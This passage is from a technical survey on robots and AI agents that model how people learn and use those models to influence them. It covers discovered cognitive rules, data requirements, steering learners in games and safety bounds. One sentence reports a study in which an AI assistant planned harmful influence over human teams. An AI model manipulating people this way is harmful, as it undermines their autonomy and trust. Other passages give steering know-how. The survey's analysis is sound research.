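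Tian and colleagues similarly assume that people act near-optimally, that people's aims stay fixed while they learn about the arm, and that people already understand the arm when their aims change. In the one-dimensional example, holding the effort weight at 1 leaves $b=0.5$ as the only explanation.

An assumption used to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well can lead to the wrong one. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person has a bias that the formula omits, such as short-sightedness, the transformer will compensate for it. A short-sighted person who under-corrects would look like someone who overestimates the arm's response. The predictions might stay accurate even though $\theta_H$ no longer represented what it was meant to, and the robot could then influence the person in unintended ways.

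New situations can distinguish between explanations that a single task cannot. If someone replaced the arm with a more responsive one, a person who had learned that the old arm was sluggish would overshoot at first and then correct themselves, whereas a person who had stopped minding the effort would keep giving the same commands. Interpreting this evidence still requires limiting how complicated the learning rule can be, because an unrestricted rule could reproduce either response.

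Biases can even make aims easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which one they want more. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk. The observer can infer the optimist's preference only if they already know that the person is optimistic, so the example supports learning about biases, but the observer still needs an assumption.

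The tie between explanations also does not always matter. In LILI, the car's reward depends on where the two cars end up, so every explanation that correctly predicts the driver's behaviour leads to the same plan. The choice of explanation matters when the agent's reward depends on the person's beliefs or aims, as in teaching, or when the agent creates situations in which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. An agent that tries to influence people is particularly likely to create such situations.

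### Extracting readable learning rules from behaviour

When a transformer updates $\theta_H$, we can't read the learning rule it uses. Psychologists and neuroscientists have a separate reason to want readable rules, since they study learning for its own sake. They usually write candidate rules by hand, but *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) points out that real rules may not match any form researchers have thought of. Several groups now fit flexible models first and then look for the rule inside them.

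In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks small enough to inspect, often with only one to four units. They fitted the networks to the choices of animals that repeatedly picked between two options whose chances of a reward changed without warning. The networks predicted individual animals' choices better than over 30 classical models did.

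A small network still has the coordinate problem, since rescaling a unit and its connections changes nothing in the predictions. Ji-An and colleagues get round this by describing the state in terms of behaviour. For two options, they use the preference

$$L=\log\frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})},$$

and plot how much $L$ changes after each kind of outcome. The preference depends only on predicted choices, so no invertible map of the hidden unit can alter it. In a network with one unit, $L$ describes the whole state, and the plot is the complete learning rule.

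Such a plot can distinguish learning rules that produce similar average performance. In a standard reinforcement-learning model, a surprising reward changes the preference a lot. A Bayesian learner with strong beliefs changes its preference little after the same surprise, and treats a failure of one option as though the other had succeeded. In one monkey's plot, surprising rewards had large effects and failures moved the animal towards indifference, which mostly matched the reinforcement-learning pattern. The plot also had features missing from the classical models, including a learning rate that depended on how strong the current preference was.

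A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices revealed an unexpected kind of forgetting. When an option failed to pay out, its value moved towards the value of the other option, instead of falling towards zero as it does in a classical model. Suppose the failing option starts at 0.8 and the alternative is worth 0.3. After enough failures, the classical model puts the first option near 0 and predicts that the animal will switch to the second. The new rule puts both at 0.3 and predicts that the animal will choose each equally often. When Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to a classical model, it did better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the network. This is good evidence that the rule was a real feature of the behaviour and not an artefact of how someone read a plot.

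They also fitted networks to three human tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants each. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot, so they summarised each network with a linear equation for how preferences change. In one task with four options, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options a person had not chosen. The summaries are readable, but they only approximate the networks and will probably be less exact for more complex behaviour.

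Other groups search for the rule directly as a formula or a short program. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) use equation discovery in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* and find that people's updates are nonlinear, unlike those in traditional models. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* combines the two approaches by fitting recurrent networks to behaviour and then deriving short equations from them.

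In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the candidate rules as programs. Software scores each program against recorded choices, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round. For each of three species in a reward-learning task, the search found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best models written by experts. Programs chosen only for accuracy can become long, so DataDIVER, the system in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, also rewards simplicity. Its programs made new predictions, some of which held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data.

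Parameter names can be misleading even in readable code. Suppose a program adds $\alpha$ to an option's value after each reward and multiplies the value by $\beta$ to get a preference. Only the product $\alpha\beta$ affects choices, so $\alpha=0.1$ with $\beta=5$ predicts the same behaviour as $\alpha=0.5$ with $\beta=1$. Even if it were named "learning rate", $\alpha$ would then be no more meaningful than one coordinate of a latent strategy.

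*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) builds checks for this into the search. Its system, DisCo, looks for parameters that rise and fall together or barely differ between people, and prompts the language model to merge or remove them. It keeps the simpler program if the fit stays about as good. DisCo also rejects programs that fit the data by improper means, for instance by using an outcome that the person had not yet seen when they chose. It tests for this by corrupting the later data and checking that the earlier predictions stay the same.

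Kwon and colleagues tested the programs on people whose data the search had not used. The score below penalises both errors and extra parameters, so lower is better.

| Task | Best standard model | DisCo, starting from a null model | DisCo, starting from a textbook model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning which option pays, as this changes | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognising words seen before | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

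Starting the search from a textbook rule helped in the planning task but hindered it in the other two. Without the check for cheating, the programs' parameters were also less consistently related to separate measurements of people's psychology. Those measurements connect a number in the model to something outside it, as labels do for a probe.

### From readable rules to influence

Research on readable rules has aimed to explain behaviour, and none of it appears to have used a discovered rule to plan how to influence people. The nearest evidence comes from handwritten rules. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models of choice or general psychological principles are better for influencing what people choose. Teams designed reward schedules to bias choices between two options. *Behavior engineering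 using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the most successful schedule was based on a quantitative model.

The competition also suggests a way to test learned rules. Two models can fit the same records equally well but produce different schedules. If one schedule works better, that is evidence for the model that produced it. Dan and colleagues propose this test as an alternative to comparing models by fit. It would have exposed the failure in the grid experiment, where the model with the best predictions inferred people's goals least accurately.

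A more readable model can be less powerful. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant that planned harmful influence over human teams had a greater effect with a learned model than with a hand-written cognitive model.

A discovered rule could in principle replace the transformer in Tian and colleagues' planner, because the planner needs only a function that returns the person's next estimate, whether that function is a network or a few lines of code. Tian and colleagues themselves hope to combine data-driven models with ones from cognitive science. But most of the discovered rules describe how people and animals learn from options that give rewards by chance. A person may learn differently if they suspect that another agent is choosing the outcomes to change their mind.

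## How much data a learned model needs, and when an assumed rule does better

A model needs more examples when the designer leaves more of it to be learned. For example, suppose a smaller version of the five-block task has only a left block and a right block, and the agent and the partner each pick one in every round. The partner then has two strategies and the agent has two actions. The designer wants to predict the partner's next pick.

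One option is to assume a copying rule: the partner's next pick matches the agent's latest one with probability $c$, whatever else has happened. Only $c$ has to come from data. If the agent estimates it as the share of $n$ rounds in which the partner copied, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

This is largest at $c=0.5$, where it takes 100 rounds to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

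The other option is a free table, with a separate probability for each situation. If the partner's next pick depends on both players' latest picks, there are 2 × 2 = 4 situations. In the worst case, each needs its own 100 rounds, 400 in total. Each extra round the partner remembers multiplies the number of situations by four, so four rounds of memory produce 256 situations, which need 25,600 rounds. Even these totals assume that all situations come up equally often, which the agent can't fully control.

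A driver who meets the same car every working day provides 100 observations in 20 weeks, 400 in about a year and a half, and 25,600 in almost a century.

Neural networks reduce the amount of data needed by treating similar histories alike, so that experience in one situation carries over to others. This is also an assumption, and it helps only if the partner responds similarly in those situations. The amount of data needed can still grow quickly. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) derives a bound on the data needed by M-FOS, a method that learns to steer other learners over a long series of games. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the inner game, and experiments with matching pennies showed the same pattern.

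### An error that more data does not remove

Now suppose that the partner copies the agent 90% of the time when its current pick is left, but only 50% of the time when its current pick is right. If the agent picks at random, the partner spends half its time at each block and copies in 70% of rounds. The copying rule settles on $c=0.7$, which is wrong by 0.2 in every situation, however many rounds the agent observes. This is *misspecification error*. *Estimation error* comes from having too few observations, and it shrinks as more arrive. The copying rule's average squared error is the sum of the two:

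$$0.2^2+\frac{0.21}{n}.$$

The free table has no misspecification error here, but its estimation error is larger: $0.68/n$ with four situations and $43.5/n$ with 256. Taking square roots gives the typical error in a predicted probability, if the observations are spread evenly:

| Rounds observed | Copying rule | Table, one round of memory | Table, four rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Nearly all situations unseen |
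| 400 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 1,100 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 25,600 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The small table overtakes the copying rule after about 12 rounds, but the large one needs about 1,100. This partner remembers only one round, so the large table's extra flexibility doesn't help.

The tables take much longer to overtake the rule if it is only slightly wrong. With copying rates of 75% and 65%, the small table needs about 250 rounds and the large one needs about 21,000, which is more than most people will ever complete with one robot.

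The error matters for some decisions and not others. Suppose the agent earns 1 point if the partner picks left next, but loses 0.3 points if it picks left itself. According to the copying rule, picking left raises the partner's chance of picking left from 30% to 70%, a gain of 0.4 points, so an agent that looks one round ahead always picks left. But when the partner's current pick is right, its next pick is a coin flip whatever the agent does, and the 0.3 points are wasted. If the penalty were 0.5 points, the agent would never pick left, although doing so would raise the chance from 10% to 90% whenever the partner's current pick is left. With no penalty, the wrong rule would do no harm, because the agent would always pick left and could not do better by picking right.

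Estimates from a wrong rule also depend on how the agent behaved while collecting data. If the agent always picks left, the partner copies it in 83% of rounds. If the agent then switches to always picking right, the rate falls to 64%. The free table's probabilities are the same under both policies. But if the agent has only ever picked left, the table has no estimate of how the partner responds when the agent picks right.

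A designer who suspects that copying depends on the partner's current pick can give the rule a second parameter, which needs 200 rounds of data in the worst case. But it is hard to know which parameter to add. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) avoided this choice in *Models that learn how humans learn* by training recurrent networks to predict the decisions of 101 people, two thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder.

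### Assumed and learned models in simulated driving

Swamy and colleagues compared their three driving agents in a situation where success depends on influencing another driver. The autonomous car is in the middle of three lanes, slightly ahead of a human-driven car, and two trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead. To succeed, the autonomous car has to merge left in front of the human driver, who will slow down to make room. The human driver is simulated by a program that maximises a reward over the next five time steps and has access to the autonomous car's plan.

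In the first experiment, this program exactly matched the assumptions of the *theory-of-mind* agent, which models the driver as maximising a reward. The *black-box* agent predicts the driver using only a neural network fitted to the driver's actions, and the third agent has no model of the driver.

| Agent | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Little | Merged in front from the start, then improved |
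| Black box | Recordings of a car driving at constant speed near the driver | Did not improve |
| Black box | Its own encounters with the driver | Did not improve |
| Black box | Its own encounters, plus examples of the best possible driving | Matched theory of mind with about 10 times as much data |
| No model of the driver | Several orders of magnitude more | Never came close |

The black-box agent failed partly because of distribution shift. The researchers had first trained both models on a driver alone on the road. The network's training data therefore included no examples of a driver reacting to another car, and it predicted that merging would not affect the driver. The car let the driver pass and merged behind, so it never collected data showing that the driver would make room if it merged in front. The theory-of-mind agent avoided this problem because its model included the driver's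 wish to avoid collisions.

Examples of the best possible driving solved the problem, but a designer usually can't collect them without already knowing how the driver responds. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people driving near one another might sometimes work instead.

The result for the agent without a model is less informative about people because that agent also had to learn how cars move, while the other two started with that information.

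The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways to make the theory of mind wrong. One driver had blind spots, one planned a single step ahead, one panicked when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the autonomous car. The theory-of-mind agent still did better than the black-box agent in every case when data was limited. With enough data, the black-box agent caught up in most cases but never overtook it, so there was no crossover like the one in the copying game.

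The wrong assumptions were not necessarily harmless. With the driver who tried to stay in front, the theory-of-mind agent wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so it merged aggressively. This got a higher reward over the whole trip because the error happened to offset the planner's short horizon, which would otherwise have made the car too cautious. Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box model to do better eventually in most settings, given the right data. In an earlier task, where the car approached from behind to make the driver move over, they found that most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

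None of these drivers adapted from one encounter to the next. Sagheb and colleagues compared their planner with RILI on simulated partners that did adapt, and again the method with more built-in structure, the planner, did better. Both methods received the partner's position, so the planner had no extra information, but it probably benefited from partners whose rules it could represent.

### What the studies with people used

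Studies with people obtain their data in different ways. The table below lists the main studies, along with *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026), in which a person and a robot arm mix and apply paint together.

| Study | Practice before meeting people | Human data for fitting | Interactions with each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air hockey (Xie and colleagues) | Games against a programmed robot | None | 40 shots per method, one person |
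| Tag (Parekh and Losey) | None | 15,000 rounds per method, from 22 people | About 680 rounds per method, learning throughout |
| Five blocks (Parekh and Losey) | 10,000 simulated interactions | None | 30 per method |
| Drone (Sagheb and colleagues) | None, model specified by hand | None | 25 per drone |
| Driving (Sagheb and colleagues) | None, model specified by hand | None | 60 per controller |
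| Cooking with a changing strategy (Hong and colleagues) | None | 24,000 time steps in each kitchen | Games of 400 steps |
| Robot arm (Tian and colleagues) | Only inside the fitted model | Practice sessions of 12 people | One session with each robot, 10 other people |
| Painting (Cuellar and colleagues) | Training of the robot's movements | Movements of earlier people | Seven rounds per system |

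The counts are not directly comparable, partly because their units differ. At ten steps per second, a typical speed for people in this kind of cooking game, 24,000 steps take 40 minutes, while a single encounter with the drone lasts as long as it takes to cross a room.

The agents also had different things to learn. In the tag game, RILI had to learn everything from scratch, including how to move, while in the five-block task it mainly had to recognise patterns it already knew. The drone and the driving controller needed no training data because their designers had supplied a model of the person. Supplying that model also takes effort, which a count of interactions does not include.

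How much data an agent needs also depends on what it can observe. RILI learns from its own rewards, while the cooking agent records every move the person makes. One interaction can therefore provide a single clue about the person's strategy or hundreds of them.

A dataset can also contain many interactions but few people. Suppose copying rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average rate among 22 people then has a standard error of at least $0.2/\sqrt{22}$, or about 0.04, even if each plays a million rounds. We can learn a lot about those 22 players from the 15,000 rounds of tag, but much less about how a new player will adapt.

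### What data cannot reveal without structure

In the copying game, where the partner follows a fixed rule, a flexible enough model eventually learns that rule. If the partner can follow any sensible learning rule, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify which one it follows.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly plays a game without knowing its partner's rewards. The paper assumes only that the partner is a *no-regret* learner. A learner's *regret* is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single strategy from the beginning, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round falls towards zero. The agent aims for the *Stackelberg value*, the highest average reward it could get by committing to one strategy while the partner plays its best reply.

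Under mild conditions, an agent that knows the partner's rewards can get as close to this value as it likes. Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent without this knowledge can't always do so. They construct two games that differ only in the partner's rewards. Whatever method the agent uses, some no-regret partner will make it fall short in one of the games by a fixed amount per round, however long they play. The agent could succeed in both games if it knew the partner's rewards, so the obstacle is learning them. Roughly speaking, a partner can make some bad moves and still have no regret, as long as those moves become rare relative to the length of the game, and it can use them to hide its rewards.

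This is a worst case, and most commuters do not try to hide what they want. But some may have a reason to, such as a driver who has noticed that the car gives way to stubborn people.

Zhang and colleagues then show that knowing something about the update rule can make the problem solvable. Suppose each player has two actions, and the partner always shifts towards the action that would have earned it more against the agent's last move, so each shift reveals which action the partner prefers against that move. The agent can play an even mixture of its actions, see which way the partner shifts, discard half of the possible mixtures, and repeat with the midpoint of those that remain. Seven tests are enough to locate the mixture where the partner's preference flips, with an error below 1% of the range, since $2^7=128$. The agent then commits to a mixture slightly to the safe side of this point,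 because at the point itself the partner would be indifferent and might choose the reply that is worse for the agent.

The second solvable case is a partner that uses stochastic mirror ascent, a method related to gradient ascent. The agent must know the partner's step size and its regulariser, the term that discourages large changes of strategy. The agent can then infer the rewards that caused each step, repeating each of its own actions many times to average out the noise.

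Both solutions require the agent to see the partner's action probabilities. A person reveals only one action at a time, and measuring a single probability to within 0.05 takes 100 rounds in the copying game.

Another way to learn what a partner wants is to pay them depending on what they do and vary the payments. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) consider a mediator who does this to find out how much a player prefers one action to another. Learning these differences to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, as in the copying game, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The number of rounds also grows with the number of possible combinations of actions, which is 4 for two players with two actions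 each and 1,024 for ten such players.

The mediator can learn and steer at the same time, and the average payment approaches zero over time. The upper bound on the average payment shrinks slowly, at about $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

The result assumes that players keep a separate memory for each "context" the mediator announces, and start afresh in a new one. A program can do this, but a driver would still remember last week's encounters after a new context was announced. An autonomous car also usually can't pay other drivers. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) investigates steering a common family of learners using only the agent's own moves, without changing anyone's payoffs.

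### Choosing among a few candidate rules

A designer who is unsure of the update rule can write down several and use the data to choose among them. Suppose the partner in the copying game either copies 90% of the time or picks at random, and so copies 50% of the time. Thirteen rounds are enough to tell which, with less than a 5% chance of error either way, if the agent concludes that the partner is a copier when it copies at least 10 times. By comparison, estimating $c$ to within 0.05 could take 100 rounds.

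The savings depend on the true rule being on the list. If the partner copies 70% of the time, Bayes' rule will make the agent almost certain, as data accumulates, that the partner picks at random, because a 70% copying rate is slightly more probable under random choice than under the 90% rule. The agent will then stop trying to influence a partner it could have influenced.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, develop this approach for a mediator who steers learners by adding to their rewards. The learners' next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards, which the researchers consider more realistic for people, who tend to give recent experience too much weight. The mediator has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and only one attempt, since it can't reset the learners. If some intervention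 always makes the candidates predict different behaviour, the number of steps needed to identify the right one is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\zeta}\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $\zeta$ measures how much the two most similar candidates differ. Because of the logarithm, a long list costs little. At $\delta=0.05$, going from 2 candidates to 1,000 less than triples the bound, provided that they remain equally distinct.

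In one experiment, the mediator tried to get two learners to cooperate in a stag hunt within 500 steps. The learners were either slow or fast, with average learning rates of 0.7 or 1.0. Success meant finishing within 0.01 of the best outcome.

| Mediator's approach | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
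| Assume fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Weigh both with Bayes' rule | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Assuming that learners were fast when they were actually slow nearly always led to failure, while the opposite mistake only wasted money. The Bayesian approach avoided most of this waste, but with slow learners it failed more often than simply assuming they were slow. If failure is much worse than overspending, a designer might reasonably assume the slow rule instead of learning the rule from data.

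A second experiment shows how much the choice of data can matter. Each of ten learners belonged to one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Two of the types learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which was different for each type, so small payments could not distinguish them from the third. A mediator that chose informative payments identified the types almost perfectly after 30 steps, while one that varied payments at random needed more than 300. The black-box car also lacked informative data, because it never merged in front and so never observed the reaction it needed to learn about.

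### Constraining or correcting a rule

A designer can leave the rule open but exclude implausible ones, instead of listing rules. In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to how players' strategies change, subject to two constraints. The players' probabilities must remain valid, and each player must move towards strategies that earn it more. With these constraints, they could steer simulated learners after only 4 samples in a stag hunt, 6 in matching pennies and 11 in a version of rock-paper-scissors with chaotic dynamics.

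Over 100 starting points in the stag hunt, the constrained method finished on average 0.0002 from the target probability. A regression without the constraints finished 0.78 away, and a small neural network that was penalised for violating the constraints, but could still violate them, finished 0.66 away. The gap was smaller in matching pennies, where the methods had 50 samples: 0.10 for the constrained method, 0.28 for the regression and 0.20 for the neural network.

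These sample counts are much smaller than those for people, but each sample contains the players' exact probabilities and how fast they are changing. The method also requires the players' payoffs. People do not always shift towards actions with higher payoffs, for example when they act out of habit or spite, and the constraint would then exclude the true rule.

Another compromise is to start with an assumed rule and fit a correction to it. Let $c_0$ be the assumed copying rate and $\bar c$ the rate observed over $n$ rounds in one situation. The agent uses

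$$\hat c=c_0+\frac{n}{n+m}\,(\bar c-c_0),$$

where $m$ is the number of observations that the assumption counts for. With no data, the estimate is the assumed rate, and with plenty it approaches the observed one. Take the partner with copying rates of 90% and 50% again, and let $c_0=0.7$ and $m=4$. After 12 rounds, or three per situation, the typical error is 0.15. The assumed rate alone has an error of 0.20 and the free table 0.24.

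The best $m$ depends on how far the assumed rate tends to be from a partner's actual rate. It is about 4 here, but would be about 80 for the partner with rates of 75% and 65%. A designer can estimate the best $m$ from how much earlier partners' rates differed from the assumed rate.

This kind of correction could also help with the trap in the driving experiment. A car that starts with a theory of mind will try to merge in front, and so collect the data that a black-box model needs. Swamy and colleagues propose such hybrids as future work, which would rely on the assumptions while data are scarce and become more flexible as data accumulate.

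The robot in the painting study by Cuellar and colleagues personalises its model of a teammate in much the same way. Its system, RAPIDDS, predicts how long a person takes over each task and where they move during it. For a new teammate, it starts with the average of earlier people's movements and uses Bayes' rule to adjust this after every round. One of the person's tasks is to secure the workpiece with either the left or the right hand. The robot has to decide which side to mix paint on first before it can see which hand the person will use. Once it has learned which hand the person tends to use, it can schedule its work on that side earlier and stay out of the way.

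Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four systems: one that adapted to both movement and timing, one that adapted only to movement, one that adapted only to timing, and one that did not adapt. Between the first round and the last three, adapting to movement significantly reduced how much the robot got in people's way ($p<0.001$), and adapting to timing significantly improved efficiency ($p<0.005$). People also preferred the systems that adapted to their movements.

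An average over people is a poor starting point when they fall into distinct groups. If half use their left hand and half their right, the robot starts by treating both sides as moderately risky. When the researchers put a high weight on keeping its distance, the robot at first stopped moving altogether while the person secured the workpiece. With two candidate models, one for each hand, it would have identified which hand the person used after about one round.

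RAPIDDS needs so little data partly because it assumes that people behave consistently. The researchers told participants which hand to use and how fast to brush, and trained them until their performance was steady. The robot therefore had to learn a fixed habit, not how the person responded to it. Cuellar and colleagues note that fatigue or reactions to the robot could change a person's behaviour. To personalise an update rule in the same way, a designer would need a starting estimate of how people adapt, which requires long recordings of earlier people working with a robot that varied its behaviour.

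## Checking safety before a learned policy influences people

An agent with enough data to predict people well can still harm them. A designer has three separate things to check before letting a learned policy influence people: whether the model predicts well, whether the policy avoids physical harm, and whether the changes it causes in people are acceptable.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee physical safety. Suppose an autonomous car wants to merge in front of a driver, and its model correctly predicts a 98% chance that the driver will brake in time. If a successful merge earns 10 points, waiting earns nothing and a collision loses 100, the expected score for merging is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 points. The car therefore merges, and causes a collision in one attempt out of 50 on average. A more accurate model would not help, because the prediction is already correct. The designer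 has to raise the collision penalty above 490 points or forbid the manoeuvre.

A car that never hits anyone may still make drivers so anxious that they avoid the motorway. An accurate model would predict this too, and a planner that gets more reward on an empty road would count it as a benefit.

### A bound on performance with new partners

Parekh and Losey derive a guarantee for RILI, which infers how each partner adapts from recent interactions. They ask how a robot that has trained with $N$ partners will perform with partners it has never met. Their answer is a *PAC-Bayes* bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least $1-\delta$,

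$$C_{\mathcal P}\;\le\;C_{\mathcal S}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\log\big(2\sqrt N/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

- $C_{\mathcal S}$ is the robot's average cost with the $N$ partners it trained with. Cost is negative reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- $C_{\mathcal P}$ is its average cost across the whole population that those partners came from, which nobody can measure directly.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.
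- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far the robot's estimates of a partner's strategy $z$ and dynamics $p$ move from the standard bell curve that they start from.

In RILI, $z$ and $p$ have ten numbers each. If every estimate keeps a standard deviation of 1 and its centre moves by 0.71, the KL term is 20 × 0.71²/2, or about 5. With $\delta=0.05$ and 40 partners, the logarithm is 5.53, so the square root is $\sqrt{10.53/80}=0.36$. If a robot's measured cost is 0.20, its true average cost would then be below 0.56, with 95% confidence.

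| Training partners | Amount added to the measured cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |

Parekh and Losey tested the bound in the circle game where each target moves by its own fixed step. They trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 targets, froze its networks and measured its cost with 1,000 new targets. The cost was below the bound every time. This is weak support, because a bound this loose would also hold for many robots that generalise badly.

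Even a correct bound guarantees little about safety. An average cost of 0.1 could mean that every partner has a slightly imperfect experience, or that one in ten has the worst possible one. The cost also reflects the robot's objective rather than the person's. In the game of tag, it is the robot's distance from the person, so the bound limits how well people can escape.

The bound holds only if the robot's weights stay fixed, although RILI normally keeps learning. New partners must also come from the same population as the old ones, so a bound from simulated partners does not apply to people. Deploying the robot can change the population, since drivers who have spent a year among autonomous cars may adapt differently from those who have never encountered one.

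### What the bound leaves out

Parekh and Losey take their formula from supervised learning, where a model learns from examples to label inputs. There, the KL term measures how far training has moved a probability distribution over the model's weights. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) describes the theory this way for examples drawn independently from one source. The formula includes this term because a model with many weights can fit its training examples partly by chance.

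For RILI, Parekh and Losey replace the weights with the latent variables $z$ and $p$, which the robot estimates afresh from each partner's behaviour. But training fits the weights of the encoders, predictor and policy to the $N$ partners, and the KL term does not include those weights.

A simple example shows that this can make the bound wrong. Suppose the encoder always outputs the standard bell curve, so the KL term is zero, and the policy ignores the encoder's output. Training chooses among a million policies, each of which fails with its own random half of all partners. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, every policy has a true average cost of 0.5. With 40 training partners, there is a 98% chance that at least one policy fails with six or fewer. Training selects the policy with the fewest failures, so the bound on its true cost is then at most 6/40 + 0.26 = 0.41, which is below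 0.5. The bound is therefore wrong at least 98% of the time, although it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

The analogy with supervised learning therefore fails when the robot trained its weights on the same partners. *VIB is Half Bayes* (2020) finds a similar gap in a related method that penalises the latent variables computed for each input. The penalty gives only part of a PAC-Bayes bound, and a fully valid bound on the true error needs a further step.

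The designer can avoid the problem by freezing every weight and then testing the robot with $N$ new partners. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

$$C_{\mathcal P}\;\le\;C_{\text{test}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This adds only 0.19 for 40 partners and 0.04 for 1,000, and needs no KL term. It still assumes the test partners represent the people the robot will meet.

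The designer can also count harms directly. If none of 40 new partners has a collision, the share of the population who would have one could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Testing 1,000 partners without a collision lowers that limit to 0.3%, but exposes all 1,000 to the risk that the test is meant to rule out.

### What a written rule makes it possible to prove

An explicit update rule lets a designer check every partner who follows it, rather than average over a sample. The designer works out the *reachable* states, which are all the beliefs a person could come to hold given what the agent is allowed to do.

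The commuting driver's belief that the car is careful falls from 80% to 29% after one unexplained stop, which cuts the odds by a factor of 10, from 4 to 0.4. By the same rule, each meeting on a clear road without a stop multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Four uneventful meetings raise them to 0.4 × 1.9⁴ = 5.2, above the original 4. If the car always leaves at least four uneventful meetings between unexplained stops, the driver's belief can never fall below 29%.

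The proof is correct, but it covers only drivers who follow the rule. Suppose a real driver gives good experiences half as much weight, so each uneventful meeting multiplies the odds by only $\sqrt{1.9}=1.38$. If the car stops without reason at every fifth meeting, this driver's belief falls to 13% after the second stop and 5% after the third.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that relying on any single model of a person "is bound to fail", and their framework plans with several. A proof can also cover several update rules. If good experiences can have anywhere from half to full weight, eight uneventful meetings between stops are enough to keep the belief at or above 29%. Covering this range makes the car more cautious, and the proof still doesn't cover a driver who never forgives a second stop.

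A designer can also search a learned update function for reachable states, but the results are only as accurate as the function. The search is more useful when the state has a known meaning, because the designer can then say which values would be dangerous.

### Learned predictions in a safety game

Engineers already use reachability to prevent collisions. In a *reach-avoid game*, the designer specifies a target set of states where the robot has finished its task and a failure set, such as all collisions. The robot tries to reach the target without failing, and the model treats the person as an opponent who tries to stop it. The solution is a value for every state $x$:

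$$V(x)=\max\Big\{g(x),\;\min\big\{l(x),\;\min_{u_R}\max_{u_H}V(x')\big\}\Big\}.$$

Here $g$ is positive in the failure set, $l$ is zero or negative in the target set, and $x'$ is the next state. The robot chooses its action $u_R$ to minimize $V(x')$, while the person chooses $u_H$ to maximize it. The inner minimum makes reaching the target count as success, and the outer maximum keeps that success from canceling out a collision. If $V(x)$ is zero or negative, the robot can finish safely from $x$ whatever the person does.

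People rarely try to cause collisions, so a robot that plans as if they might waits more than it needs to. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) treat the person as the opponent in a game and use learned predictions to limit what the opponent can do. In their method, SLIDE, a neural network predicts several ways the person might move, given the robot's plan. SLIDE keeps the sufficiently likely movements and restricts the opponent to the range between their smallest and largest actions. The state includes the robot's current predictions, so the robot can also plan for how they will change.

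SLIDE was tested in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person prefers to take a different type of object from the robot, so the robot can influence the person by reaching for a bottle early. On average, SLIDE's predictions cut the opponent's range of actions to about 8 out of a possible 20, compared with about 12 for a predictor that ignored the robot's plan.

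| Robot's method | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Opponent can do anything | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
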